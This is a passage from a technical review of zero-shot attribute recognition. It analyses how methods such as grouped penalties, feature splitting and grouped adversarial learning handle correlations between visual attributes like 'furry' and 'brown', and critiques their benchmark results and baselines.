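| aPY-25, unseen | 0.273 | 0.271 | 0.260 | 0.299 |
| aPY-25, hard-seen | 0.285 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.332 |
| aPY-25, all-seen | 0.377 | 0.318 | 0.256 | 0.302 |
| CUB, unseen | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.211 |
| CUB, hard-seen | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.296 |
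| CUB, all-seen | 0.237 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.265 |

On AwA and aPY-25, the grouped penalty made the detectors more accurate on new classes and less accurate on familiar ones. This is what we would expect if they had stopped using colour, which helps identify fur on familiar animals but misleads on new ones. Better recognition of fur alone should have improved accuracy on both. The simulation had the same trade-off.

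The gain on unseen classes seems to depend on the groups, not just on having a penalty that keeps detectors from fitting the seen classes too closely. The lasso and the all-sharing penalty also lowered scores on the all-seen images of these two datasets, by between 5.1 and 12.1 points, but neither raised them on the unseen ones by more than about 0.1.

The hard-seen images of aPY-25 are perhaps the best evidence. The score rose from 0.285 to 0.332 on these images but fell from 0.377 to 0.302 on the full set of images from the same classes. Neither set contains a new kind of object, so an unfamiliar appearance can't explain the difference. Jayaraman and colleagues call the losses on familiar images mild, which is fair for AwA but less so for the 7.5-point drop on aPY-25.

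CUB doesn't fit the pattern. Its gains were similar on unseen (2.8 points), hard-seen (2.6) and all-seen images (2.9), which looks like a general improvement. Selecting features jointly for related attributes pools their labels, and that may help when there are 312 attributes to learn.

They also tested an earlier method by Farhadi and colleagues, which looks for features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without, repeats this for buses and other classes, and pools the results. It scored 0.191 on new birds and 0.273 on new aPY-25 objects, below the grouped penalty on both. It also needs labels for individual images, which AwA lacks. If the cars with visible wheels also show more metal, comparing cars with cars doesn't separate the two attributes.

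Jayaraman and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using held-out images from unseen classes, which favours all the methods because a real zero-shot system would not have these images. In their supplement, they examined whether hard-seen images could be used instead. On CUB, the $\lambda$ that worked best on hard-seen images gave an average precision of 0.224 on new species, compared with 0.215 for the $\lambda$ that worked best on all-seen images. This is useful in practice because anyone with image-level labels can collect the exceptions in their own training classes. The supplement extends the finding to all three datasets, but it is unclear how that could work for AwA, which has no hard-seen set.

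### From better detectors to better classification

Jayaraman and colleagues then fed the detectors' outputs into direct attribute prediction. Accuracy on new classes rose from 26.3% to 30.6% on AwA and from 9.7% to 10.7% on CUB, and fell from 20.1% to 19.4% on aPY-25. (Guessing would give 10%, 1% and 8.3%.)

The gain on AwA is larger than one might expect from a 1.3-point improvement in detection, probably because direct attribute prediction multiplies 85 probabilities. If several detectors respond to the same brown color, the product counts that evidence several times. Detectors that use different features can make the product more reliable even if each is only slightly more accurate.

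Jayaraman and colleagues suspect that the small loss on aPY-25 occurred because 25 attributes are too few for this classifier. Another of their experiments supports the view that the detectors themselves had improved. They clustered images of the new classes by their attribute scores, without using class descriptions, and measured how well the clusters matched the true classes on a scale from 0 to 1. On aPY-25 the match improved from 0.18 to 0.25, the largest gain on any of the datasets, but still far below the 0.64 achieved by clustering with the true attributes.

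### Cases where the correlated cue helped

In one photograph, the standard detector labelled New York's wedge-shaped Flatiron Building "3D boxy", probably because most buildings in city scenes are boxy. In another, it applied the label "brown underparts" to a bird whose underparts were covered in black grime. The grouped detectors got both right. To detect "brown wing", the standard detector relied mostly on the bird's head, while the grouped one relied almost entirely on the wing.

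The grouped detectors failed where the standard ones succeeded mainly when the image was blurred or the object was very small. In one low-resolution picture of a bird, they missed "feather", which could be inferred from other parts of the bird even though no feathers were clearly visible. Similarly, a detector restricted to texture can't use the colour cue that helped with the blurry brown animal in the first section.

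Separating attributes also doesn't help when an attribute looks different in the new class. In the later chapter *Divide, Share, and Conquer*, Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues point out that a fluffy dog and a fluffy towel look little alike. They propose training a separate detector of each attribute for each category, rather than a single "fluffy" detector that works everywhere.

### The same penalty in deep networks

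The features used in 2014 kept colour and texture largely separate. Deep networks learn their own features, and a single feature may describe both colour and texture.

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, tested the grouped penalty on deep-network features. Kristen Grauman was an author of both studies. To find the attributes most affected by a companion, they divided a detector's average output on images with the companion by its average output on images without it. "Blue" depended heavily on "coastal", for example, and "spots" on "long leg". They then tested the 20 most affected attributes on AwA's unseen animals:

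| Method | Average precision without the companion | With the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.4 | 72.2 |
| Grouped penalty | 18.4 | 70.2 |
| Feature splitting | 20.8 | 72.8 |

The detector with the grouped penalty did worse than the standard detector in both cases. I'd expect this if each deep feature already mixes colour and texture, since choosing among such features can't separate the two.

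Singh and colleagues instead propose feature splitting, which divides the features into two halves. When a training image shows "spots" without long legs, only the first half learns from it, and the method holds the second half at its recent average. All other images train both halves. The detector can therefore still use long legs as a cue for "spots" when they are present, while half of its features also learn from images of spots without long legs.

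The gain of 1.4 points on AwA is small, and a replication did not reproduce it. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) reproduced the improvements on three other datasets but found a drop in performance on AwA. There are only ten unseen animals, so the images of "spots" without long legs come from very few classes, and small differences between methods are hard to trust.

Xu, Xian and colleagues (2022), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning*, had more success by letting the whole network adapt to the penalty. For each attribute, their network learns a prototype, a list of numbers that it compares with the features at every location in the image. The best match gives the attribute's score, and its position shows which part of the image the score came from. They were concerned about birds like Scott's oriole, which has a black crown and a yellow belly. A network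 trained on yellow warblers, which are yellow in both places, might use the yellow in one place to detect it in the other.

They added the grouped penalty to the prototypes and measured how often the network located the right body part. On CUB, this rate rose from 35.2% to 49.0%, and the rate for heads rose from 38.8% to 60.2%. Without the penalty, the network sometimes confused "white throat" with "white belly". But accuracy on new classes rose by only 0.3 points on CUB, 1.4 on AwA2 and 0.5 on SUN.

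Part of the reason may be that a separate linear compatibility layer, not the prototypes, predicts the class from features averaged over the whole image. Xu and colleagues use the prototypes to shape the network's features during training. The compatibility layer has no penalty of its own and can still combine crown and belly features.

### Correlations worth using

Some researchers think separating correlated attributes is the wrong goal. Jiang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Learning Discriminative Latent Attributes for Zero-Shot Classification* that fur varies too much to learn as one attribute. Black fur and white fur look quite different, so it may be easier to detect "furry and black" and "furry and white". They also object to hand-made groups like those of 2014, because they think real relationships between attributes are usually too complex to define in advance.

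Their method learns combinations of attributes, which they call latent attributes, by minimising

$$\|X-DY\|^2+\alpha\,\|Y-WA\|^2+\beta\,\|H-UY\|^2$$

$X$ contains the image features, $A$ the attributes of the training images and $H$ their classes. $Y$ contains the scores for the latent attributes. The first term requires these scores to reconstruct the image features, the second keeps them close to weighted combinations of the named attributes, and the third makes them useful for distinguishing the seen classes. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the three terms. One learned combination grouped "water", "ocean" and "swims".

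On aPY, the latent attributes beat a version that learned the named attributes directly. The best variant reached 53.7% on aPY and 82.5% on AwA. The AwA figure comes from the older split, which overlapped with ImageNet, so it is not comparable with recent results.

*Dual Relation Mining Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combines both ideas. One module of the network learns relationships between attributes across a batch of training images. Another separates attributes that occupy the same region, such as "black crown" and "black forehead", by giving each attribute its own weighting of the features. The relationship module alone raised accuracy on CUB from 71.5% to 74.9%, and the separating module alone raised it to 74.0%. But adding the relationship module to a network that already had the separating module and combined features from several layers raised accuracy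 by only 0.2 points on CUB and 0.1 on SUN. Learned relationships seem to help a weak network much more than one that already has better evidence for each attribute. This agrees with the simulation, where clearer evidence of fur made the detector rely less on colour.

These experiments all test on new classes of the same general kind as the training classes, such as new birds after training on birds, or new scenes after training on scenes. They are good evidence that many correlations carry over in such conditions, but we can't use them to determine which ones will carry over to a different selection of classes.

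For that it helps to ask why two attributes go together. Some correlations are structural, meaning that anatomy or physics keeps them in place. Others are incidental and come from the choice of classes:

| Attributes | Why they go together | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Ears and eyes | Vertebrate anatomy | Rare |
| Flippers and swimming | Flippers work by pushing water | Rare |
| Swimming and ocean | Many of the swimming animals in AwA are marine | Hippopotamus |
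| Spots and long legs | Giraffes and dalmatians have both | Leopard |
| Wheels and metal | Most of the wheeled objects were modern vehicles | Wooden carriage |

A swimming detector that responds to flippers should work on almost any new animal, but one that responds to the open sea will miss the hippopotamus, one of the unseen animals in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Their combination of "water", "ocean" and "swims" therefore contains both kinds of correlation. The training objective cannot distinguish between them because it measures only how well the combination fits the seen classes.

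The 2014 attribute groups don't make this distinction either, because they sort attributes by meaning. Flippers are a body part and swimming is an activity, so the penalty discourages feature sharing between them, even though they are correlated about as reliably as any pair in the table.

Removing correlations everywhere would also make some attributes impossible to detect in practice. AwA's nine attribute groups include nutrition, behaviour and character, and a photograph of a resting animal shows none of these directly. A detector for "eats meat" has to rely on correlated cues, such as teeth, claws or general resemblance to other predators.

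Jayaraman and colleagues have a stronger case for visible attributes like fur, where the image usually contains direct evidence. Even there, a correlation can be useful without always holding. In the two-score example, using colour still helped as long as a little more than half of the training correlation remained. The difficult cases are correlations like the one between yellow crown and yellow belly, which holds in many birds for biological reasons and fails in others. A general rule about meaning seems unlikely to settle those cases.

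### Attribute-Centric Representations

The Attribute-Centric Representations network of Chen and colleagues (December 2025) is designed to separate attributes while the features are still forming. It builds on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and updates a list of numbers for each patch through a series of layers. The network adds a set of small specialised components, called experts, to each layer. One router scores the experts for the whole image, another scores them for each patch, and the network blends the two scores. Only the few highest-scoring experts update the patch. At the end, another router selects the most relevant patches for each attribute, and the scores of those patches form the attribute score.

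Three extra training terms control the routing. One spreads the work over the experts, one keeps several experts in play for each patch, and one encourages a patch to use the same experts from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues removed each part in turn. The first column gives accuracy when only unseen classes are possible answers, and the other two come from generalised zero-shot learning:

| Version, on AwA2 | Unseen classes only | Unseen, generalised | Seen, generalised |
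|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 61.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% |
| Full network | 79.1% | 74.1% | 86.3% |
| Without layer consistency | 71.5% | 62.0% | 89.6% |
| Without patch routing | 72.4% | 66.0% | 89.2% |
| Without spreading the work | 75.7% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| Without several experts in play | 75.1% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Adding the consistency term raised accuracy on unseen animals from 62.0% to 74.1% and lowered it on seen ones from 89.6% to 86.3%. This resembles the 2014 result but is weaker evidence about correlations. In generalised zero-shot learning, a network can gain accuracy on unseen classes and lose it on seen ones just by predicting seen classes less often, with no change in its attribute scores. That can't fully explain the gain here, because accuracy also rose by 7.6 points when predictions were restricted to unseen classes. On CUB, the consistency term improved accuracy on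 both unseen birds, from 71.7% to 72.8%, and seen ones, from 77.8% to 82.2%.

This design may not separate "furry" from "brown". Routing patches to different experts can keep a bird's crown apart from its belly, but fur and its colour are in the same patch. Even if one expert handles texture and another colour, the network adds their updates to the same list of numbers, and a linear layer computes all the attributes from that list. Chen and colleagues show that some experts specialise in plumage texture and others in blocks of solid colour, which is encouraging. But others specialise in foliage or in bands of sky and water, and these could just as easily supply incidental cues. No attribute groups guide the experts, though Chen and colleagues suggest adding some.

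These tests don't vary the attribute correlations. CUB's image-level labels would allow a hard-seen test like the one from 2014, but the study reports only class accuracy and, for the attributes, example images.

### CV-DCLR

In *CV-DCLR* (July 2026), Wang, Song and colleagues address what they call semantic entanglement. In their example, a classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky because the two share fur texture and ear shape. Their method separates whole classes rather than individual attributes.

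Each training image has a list of candidate classes, containing the true class and some visually similar distractors. One part of the network compares the image with each candidate's attribute row. A second part combines the image and all the candidate rows into one representation, then removes each candidate in turn and measures how far the representation moves. If it moves little when "husky" is removed and a lot when "wolf" is removed, "wolf" counts as the better explanation. A learned gate sets the weight of each part.

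Wang and colleagues call the second part causal, but its intervention deletes a class's entire row inside the network. It doesn't change the colour of the wolf's fur, so it doesn't test whether the network would still recognise the fur in another colour.

The experiments raised the proportion of distractors, $q$, from 0.01 to 0.07. With only unseen classes as possible answers, CV-DCLR's accuracy on CUB fell from 72.1% to 65.1%, while that of TransZero, an earlier attention-based method, fell from 62.9% to 28.7%. On AwA2, CV-DCLR fell from 73.5% to 70.8% and TransZero from 65.4% to 61.2%. In the AwA2 ablations at $q$ = 0.07, accuracy was 48.1% with the first part alone, 56.2% without the causal part, 63.5% without the gate and 70.8% with the full method. At $q$ = 0.01, accuracy was slightly higher without the gate (74.2%) than with the full method (73.5%).

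These differences are large, but they concern ambiguous class labels. Adding "husky" to the candidates for a wolf photograph does not change the class–attribute table or the split, so the correlation between "furry" and "brown" is the same at $q$ = 0.07 as at 0.01, among both the seen and the unseen classes. The experiment therefore does not test correlation shift.

The comparison may also be unfair. The setup treats the true class as hidden among the candidates, but CV-DCLR's training loss uses the true class directly. If the other methods had only the candidate lists, their task was harder.

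Wang and colleagues write that TransZero slightly outperforms CV-DCLR on AwA2 at $q$ = 0.01, with a combined score for seen and unseen classes of 70.5% against 69.2%. They attribute the gap to CV-DCLR discarding helpful background cues, such as green grass behind a horse, which would be the same trade-off that Jayaraman and colleagues found. But the results table in Wang and colleagues' paper lists TransZero at 68.0%, below CV-DCLR, so there is no loss to explain.

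## Training for the correlations of the classes to come

Whether a "swims" detector should respond to the open sea depends on which animals it will be used on. The class–attribute table provides that information in advance because it also has rows for the unseen classes. Most methods use those rows only at test time, to match an image to a class. Chemmengath and colleagues also use them during training. Their method, grouped adversarial learning, compares the attribute correlations of the seen and unseen classes and discourages the detectors from relying on correlations that differ between the two.

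They argue that descriptions are much easier to get than photographs. Pictures of the endangered red wolf are scarce, but you can read in an encyclopedia that it is large and carnivorous, with slender legs and long ears.

### Measuring the change for one pair

For each pair of attributes, the method needs two correlations. One is $\rho_s$, which comes from the labelled training data. The other is $\rho_u$, which comes from the rows of the unseen classes, on the assumption that each of these classes is equally likely to appear. The harmful part of the change is

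$$\Delta_{corr}=\max\{\,\text{sgn}(\rho_s)\,(\rho_s-\rho_u),\;0\,\}$$

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. "Furry" and "brown" had a correlation of 0.6 in the seen classes of the first section and −0.33 in the unseen ones. That gives 1 × (0.6 + 0.33) = 0.93. Two other invented pairs show what the rest of the formula does:

| Pair | $\rho_s$ | $\rho_u$ | $\Delta_{corr}$ |
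|---|---|---|---|
| "Furry" and "brown" | 0.6 | −0.33 | 0.93 |
| A negative correlation that reverses | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A positive correlation that gets stronger | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

The sign factor makes the measure work for negative correlations too. Flooring the measure at zero excludes any pair whose correlation gets stronger, since a detector that uses the other attribute as evidence will then do even better than in training.

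The 2021 version of the paper has a minus sign after sgn($\rho_s$), where the formula above multiplies. This is almost certainly a misprint. With the minus sign, "furry" and "brown" would score only 0.07, while an unchanged positive correlation would score 1. The 2020 preprint has the product, and only the product fits the published averages, which go as low as 0.016.

### Why reweighting doesn't work

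The usual remedy for target shift is simpler and weights each training example by its label's frequency in the test data divided by that label's frequency in the training data. This would work well if "furry" and "brown" were the only attributes. Classes that are furry but not brown make up a tenth of the seen classes and a third of the unseen ones, so their images get a weight of 3.33. Images of furry brown classes get 0.42. After reweighting, the two attributes have a correlation of −0.33 in the training data, as they do in the unseen classes.

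With a full class–attribute table, however, the label is the whole row. In the small table of the first section, the seen classes are the tiger, the horse and the giant panda, and the rows of the unseen zebra and skunk match none of theirs. Each seen row therefore has a frequency of zero among the unseen classes, so every training image gets a weight of zero. If one of the unseen classes were a donkey, its row would match the horse's, and the system would train only on horses.

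One could choose class weights that match only the correlations between pairs of attributes, rather than the full rows. But AwA2 has 3,570 pairs of attributes and only 40 seen classes, so 40 weights would have to match thousands of correlations at once. According to Chemmengath and colleagues, the main advantage of adversarial training over reweighting is that it also works with linear compatibility methods, which don't train separate attribute detectors. One detector can also have several adversaries, each working against a different correlation.

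### From pairs to groups

Training each of AwA2's 85 attributes against each of the others would take 7,140 adversaries, so the method sorts the attributes into three to ten groups. It does this with spectral co-clustering, an algorithm that rearranges a table into blocks of similar entries, using $\Delta_{corr}$ as the distance between attributes. This should put attributes whose correlations persist in the same group, where they can share features, and separate pairs whose correlations change.

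One of the groups for AwA2 was "lean", "swims", "fish", "arctic", "coastal", "ocean" and "water". Jayaraman and colleagues grouped attributes by meaning, so they would have separated "swims", an activity, from "ocean", a habitat. Because the two share a group here, the "swims" detector can still use the sea as a cue. That is reasonable for the standard split, whose unseen animals include dolphins and seals, but it would be a poor choice if the only unseen swimmers were hippopotamuses, which live in rivers and lakes.

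Each group $i$ has its own encoder $h_i$, which turns the image features into a representation for that group. A primary predictor $f_{ii}$ reads this representation and scores the group's own attributes. For every other group $j$, an adversary $f_{ij}$ reads the same representation and tries to predict the attributes of group $j$. Five groups need 5 primary predictors and 20 adversaries. The training objective is

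$$\min_{f_{ii},\,h_i}\;\max_{f_{ij},\,i\neq j}\;\sum_k\Big[\ell_{ZSL}(x_k)-\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\Delta_{ij}\,\ell_{adv}\big(f_{ij}(h_i(x_k)),\phi_j(x_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_{ZSL}$ is the loss of whatever zero-shot method one starts from. It compares the attribute scores of all the groups, taken together, with the class rows. The second part is the adversaries' loss on $\phi_j(x_k)$, the attributes of group $j$ for image $x_k$. Training again uses a gradient reversal layer.

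The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is the largest $\Delta_{corr}$ of any pair with one attribute in group $i$ and the other in group $j$. This is rather crude because if "furry" and "brown" are in different groups, their $\Delta_{corr}$ of 0.93 sets the weight for every pair between those groups, including pairs whose correlations hardly change.

Chemmengath and colleagues don't derive the rule that the weight should be proportional to $\Delta_{corr}$, but the two-score example of fur and colour offers a check. With the same simplifications as before and a training correlation of 0.6, these are the values of $\lambda$ that produce the ideal detector:

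| Test correlation | $\Delta_{corr}$ | Best $\lambda$ | Best $\lambda$ / $\Delta_{corr}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.29 | 1.4 |
| −0.6 | 1.2 | 3.42 | 2.9 |

So proportional weights are about right if the correlation only weakens or disappears, but too small if it reverses completely. Weights that are too small are probably safer than weights that are too large, which produce the overcorrection seen in the simulation. The right constant depends on how visible the attributes are, but the method uses one $\lambda$ for all the groups.

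The encoders and predictors are all linear, and the adversaries are used only during training, so the finished classifier differs from an ordinary linear compatibility model only in its weight matrix. It cannot represent anything the ordinary model can't, so any gain must come from how the weights were trained.

### How much the correlations change

Chemmengath and colleagues averaged $\Delta_{corr}$ over all attribute pairs in the four standard datasets. They also built a correlation-shift split of each dataset (marked CS below). They used a greedy search to choose held-out classes that made $\Delta_{corr}$ as large as possible, without changing the number of classes in each part.

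| Dataset | Unseen classes | Mean $\Delta_{corr}$, standard split | Mean of the top half of pairs | Mean $\Delta_{corr}$, CS split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 10 | 0.161 | 0.319 | 0.255 |
| aPY | 12 | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.132 |
| CUB | 50 | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| SUN | 72 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.074 |

On AwA2, the top half of the attribute pairs averages 0.319 and all pairs average 0.161, so the bottom half averages about 0.003. Roughly half of the correlations are therefore about as strong among the unseen animals as among the training animals, or stronger.

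The datasets with the fewest unseen classes have the largest shifts, and chance may be much of the reason. For two unrelated attributes, the chance correlations from the first section (about 0.16 among 40 random classes and 0.33 among 10) give an average $\Delta_{corr}$ of

$$0.4\left(0.16+\sqrt{0.16^2+0.33^2}\right)\approx 0.21$$

The measured 0.161 is below that. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, so it would overstate the figure for datasets in which most attributes are rare. The shift is still real for the ten animals in the test, and a detector that relies on the old correlations will get them wrong. But the shift doesn't mean that new animals differ systematically from familiar ones, and ten other animals would probably bring different changes.

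### Results

The experiments started from four existing methods. ALE is the linear compatibility method of Akata and colleagues. DeViSE and SJE use the same dot product but penalise mistakes differently. DeViSE counts every wrong class that scores too high, SJE counts only the worst one, and ALE puts most of the emphasis on the top of the ranking. The fourth method, softmax, uses the standard loss for training classifiers. This table gives per-class accuracy (%) without and with grouped adversarial learning:

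| | aPY | AwA2 | CUB | SUN | aPY-CS | AwA2-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 32.8 → 38.3 | 52.9 → 58.2 | 50.0 → 52.3 | 61.9 → 62.2 | 21.1 → 24.3 | 25.3 → 42.5 |
| DeViSE | 33.3 → 38.9 | 57.7 → 59.4 | 44.1 → 51.7 | 55.7 → 57.4 | 19.5 → 25.7 | 33.1 → 38.2 |
| SJE | 32.9 → 40.5 | 58.3 → 62.2 | 49.4 → 53.2 | 53.5 → 60.3 | 18.7 → 23.9 | 27.9 → 40.2 |
| Softmax | 33.8 → 40.0 | 55.4 → 62.1 | 50.1 → 52.2 | 61.7 → 60.8 | 18.4 → 24.6 | 32.1 → 41.5 |

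Accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking result was for ALE on AwA2-CS, where accuracy fell by more than half on the harder split and grouped adversarial learning restored 17.2 points.

These results are no longer among the best. Chemmengath and colleagues claimed the highest accuracy so far on aPY and SUN in their 2020 preprint, but in the 2021 version they dropped the claim and listed newer methods that reached 46.7% on aPY and 63.6% on SUN. It still matters whether the gains come from correcting correlation shift, as they believe.

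### Weak baselines

Chemmengath and colleagues had no official code for ALE, DeViSE and SJE, so they used a public reimplementation. On AwA2 its version of ALE scored 52.9%, while Xian and colleagues had reported 62.5% with the same image features and split. Grouped adversarial learning raised the weaker version to 58.2%, which is still below the published figure for plain ALE. Counting all three methods on the four standard splits, the improved version beats the published baseline in only 5 of 12 cases. (Xian and colleagues later corrected a fault in their splits, but they saw no significant difference in performance.)

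One of the two largest gains on the standard splits, 7.6 points for DeViSE on CUB, probably came mostly from making up for a poor starting point. CUB's correlations barely change from the training classes to the unseen ones, so the method had little to correct. The reimplemented DeViSE scored 44.1% there, against a published 52.0%, and the extra training raised it to 51.7%.

The other 7.6-point gain, for SJE on aPY, is harder to dismiss because its baseline matches the published 32.9% exactly. But aPY is the least reliable of the four datasets. Xian and colleagues found that results on it depended heavily on which classes they set aside for tuning, and they don't consider results on small datasets like aPY conclusive.

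Tuning alone can change these scores by several points. When Xian and colleagues tested SJE on AwA2's unseen animals, it scored 65.5% after training on the original AwA's images and 61.9% after training on AwA2's own. They traced such differences to the settings selected for SJE on each dataset. Grouped adversarial learning has more settings to tune than the baselines, including $\lambda$ and the number of groups, and its results are single figures with no range over repeated runs.

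### Do the gains follow the shift?

The method's gains on the standard splits don't quite follow the size of the correlation shift, which they should if it works by correcting that shift. Averaged over the four starting methods, the gain was 6.2 points on aPY, 4.4 on AwA2, 4.0 on CUB and 2.0 on SUN. AwA2 has more than eight times the shift of CUB, but its gain was about the same.

Results on the harder splits are mixed. On AwA2, the average gain grew from 4.4 to 11.0 points, as expected. On aPY, the shift nearly doubled but the gain fell from 6.2 to 5.2 points. Because the baseline was also lower, the gain as a percentage of the baseline still rose, from 19% to 27%.

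SUN would have been a useful third case, with its 72 unseen classes and much steadier results. Its shift rose from 0.016 to 0.074, the level of the standard aPY split, but Chemmengath and colleagues considered the increase too small and ran no experiments on SUN-CS.

The harder splits also change more than the correlations. Pool the sixteen classes of the "furry" and "brown" example and look for the split with the largest $\Delta_{corr}$:

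| | Furry and brown | Furry only | Brown only | Neither | Correlation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seen classes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Six unseen classes | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

$\Delta_{corr}$ is now 2, the highest possible value, because the search moved every counterexample out of the training data. No training method can work out from these ten classes whether "furry" means fur or brownness, and an adversary that removes colour will remove the "furry" label too. A real search with 85 attributes can't be this extreme, but it will still tend to remove counterexamples from training. It may also hold out animals that look unlike the rest, so their fur or flippers would look unfamiliar regardless of the correlations.

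Detectors that rely on the wrong cue can't explain all of ALE's drop from 52.9% to 25.3%, because a large part of the drop remains after the correction. Averaged over the four methods, the drop from moving to AwA2-CS was 26.5 points without grouped adversarial learning and 19.9 with it. On aPY, the average drop from changing the split was 13.8 points without it and 14.8 with it, so the method did not reduce the drop there.

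We can rule out overlap with ImageNet as an explanation. Chemmengath and colleagues don't mention keeping ImageNet's classes out of the new test sets, but any overlap would have made the harder splits easier.

### What the ablations add

The appendix of the 2020 preprint has better evidence. It tests the method with groups based on meaning in place of groups based on $\Delta_{corr}$, and with equal weights for all adversaries in place of weights based on $\Delta_{corr}$. These are averages over the four starting methods:

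| | aPY | AwA2 | CUB | SUN | aPY-CS | AwA2-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversaries (baseline) | 33.2 | 56.1 | 48.4 | 58.2 | 19.4 | 29.6 |
| Groups by meaning, equal weights | – | 52.7 | 49.4 | – | – | 34.1 |
| Groups by meaning, $\Delta_{corr}$ weights | – | 54.5 | 50.4 | – | – | 34.7 |
| $\Delta_{corr}$ groups, equal weights | 34.8 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 57.8 | 15.2 | 37.9 |
| $\Delta_{corr}$ groups, $\Delta_{corr}$ weights | 39.4 | 60.5 | 52.4 | 60.2 | 24.6 | 40.6 |

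The version with groups by meaning and equal weights builds its groups and weights without information about the unseen classes. It lost 3.4 points on the standard AwA2 split and gained 4.5 on the harder split, AwA2-CS. We would expect this if removing correlations lowers accuracy where most of them hold and raises it where many fail. I find it the most convincing sign in the study that correlation shift matters on AwA2-CS. For ALE alone, this version recovered 8.3 of the 17.2 points.

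On AwA2, most of the remaining gain came from the groups. With groups based on $\Delta_{corr}$, the weights made almost no difference on the standard split and added 2.7 points on the harder one. The comparison between the two kinds of groups isn't entirely fair, because Chemmengath and colleagues tuned the number of $\Delta_{corr}$ groups for each dataset and method, while the groups based on meaning were predefined.

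On aPY-CS, adversaries with equal weights reduced accuracy to 15.2%, well below the baseline, and using the $\Delta_{corr}$ weights instead raised it to 24.6%. Choosing which correlations to leave alone seems to have mattered more there than removing correlations in general.

A placebo test would be more informative than any of these comparisons. One could compute $\Delta_{corr}$ from the rows of ten animals that are not in the test, and train with the resulting groups and weights. If accuracy improved just as much, the benefit would have little to do with the particular unseen classes. Measuring attribute detection directly would also help, because the results on real images include only class accuracy, which can improve while attribute detection gets worse.

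Replications might have answered some of this, but there seem to be none, and later studies appear not to have adopted the correlation-shift splits.

### Knowing the classes in advance

An ordinary zero-shot classifier can take on a new class as soon as someone writes a row for it. Grouped adversarial learning loses some of this advantage, because a new row changes the correlations, and with them the weights and possibly the groups. The network then needs retraining on the original images. In the "furry" and "brown" example, adding a seventh unseen class that is both furry and brown changes $\rho_u$ from −0.33 to −0.17 and $\Delta_{corr}$ from 0.93 to 0.77.

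This is acceptable for someone who wants to find red wolves and a few other known species in photographs from one forest, but much less so for a system that has to handle whatever descriptions its users supply.

Generative methods also need the unseen classes' rows before training ends, because they use those rows to create artificial image features and then train a classifier on the features. One of these methods, f-CLSWGAN, reached 61.5% on CUB, compared with at most 53.2% for grouped adversarial learning, and the two were about level on SUN. But many researchers still define the task more strictly. Chen and colleagues' definition gives training access only to labelled images of the seen classes and their attributes. *ZeroDiff++* (2026), which also tries to reduce spurious correlations between images and descriptions, likewise defines the training set as covering only seen classes.

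In the two-score example, with a test correlation of −0.33, the ordinary detector is right 71.2% of the time, a detector that ignores colour 77.3%, and the ideal detector for that correlation 78.2%. Ignoring colour therefore achieves 6.1 of the 7.0 points of possible improvement without knowing the future correlation. But if the correlation stays at 0.6, ignoring colour lowers accuracy by 2.7 points. In this simple model, the unseen rows are useful mainly for finding the correlations that will hold, which fits the results on aPY-CS.

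The conditional adversary of Funke and colleagues is meant to produce the detector that ignores colour, and it requires no information about future classes. A comparison on the correlation-shift splits would be interesting, but they tested their method on digits and faces, not on zero-shot learning.

Chemmengath and colleagues also left the seen classes out of their tests. They explain that they tailored the model to the unseen classes, so it would be unwise to expect it to do equally well with seen classes present. This is a serious limitation. Rossi, Fiorentino and colleagues (2024) call tests on unseen classes alone unrealistic, because a deployed model will often encounter seen classes too. For example, a camera in the red wolf's forest will also photograph deer.

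The task is much harder when seen classes are also allowed as answers. In tests by Xian and colleagues, ALE's accuracy on AwA2's ten unseen classes was 62.5% when it could choose only among those ten, but 14.0% when it could choose among all fifty. In the second case, its accuracy on the seen classes was 81.8%. The 48.5-point drop is much larger than the 5.3 points that grouped adversarial learning added on that split, and nobody seems to have tested whether the method reduces the drop or increases it.

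In principle, the method could account for seen classes by computing the future correlation over every class that might appear. For "furry" and "brown", the correlation across all sixteen classes is (25 − 9)/64 = 0.25, so $\Delta_{corr}$ would fall from 0.93 to 0.35, reducing the adversary's weight. The detector would then still rely partly on colour, which helps with seen classes but hurts with unseen ones.

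## Dividing the same classes differently between training and testing

Chemmengath and colleagues tested only linear models on their correlation-shift splits. Many later zero-shot methods are generative and work in the opposite direction, from attributes to image features. A generator learns this mapping and produces features for the unseen classes, then an ordinary classifier learns those classes from the generated features.

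### What a generator learns

The generator doesn't draw pictures. A pretrained network first reduces every photograph to a list of numbers (2,048 in most of these experiments), and the generator only has to produce lists like these. Its input is the row $a$ of a class plus some random noise $z$, so one row can give many different lists. In CLSWGAN, the model called f-CLSWGAN in the previous section, a second network called the critic scores how real a list looks for a given row. The two networks pull in opposite directions:

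$$\min_G\;\max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(v,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(a,z),a)\big]$$

Here $v$ is a real list of features, $G$ is the generator and $D$ is the critic. Training the critic widens the gap between real and generated scores, and training the generator narrows it. An extra term favours features that a classifier assigns to the right class. After training, the generator receives the rows of the unseen classes and produces hundreds or thousands of feature lists for each class.

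In principle this direction is safer, because a generator learns how each combination of attributes looks, and target shift doesn't change that. In the two-score example, a perfect generator would give furry white animals an average fur score of 0.75 and an average colour score of −0.75, and smooth brown animals the reverse. A classifier trained on generated examples of these two classes would treat brownness as evidence against fur and be right 85.6% of the time, even though most brown animals in the generator's training data were furry.

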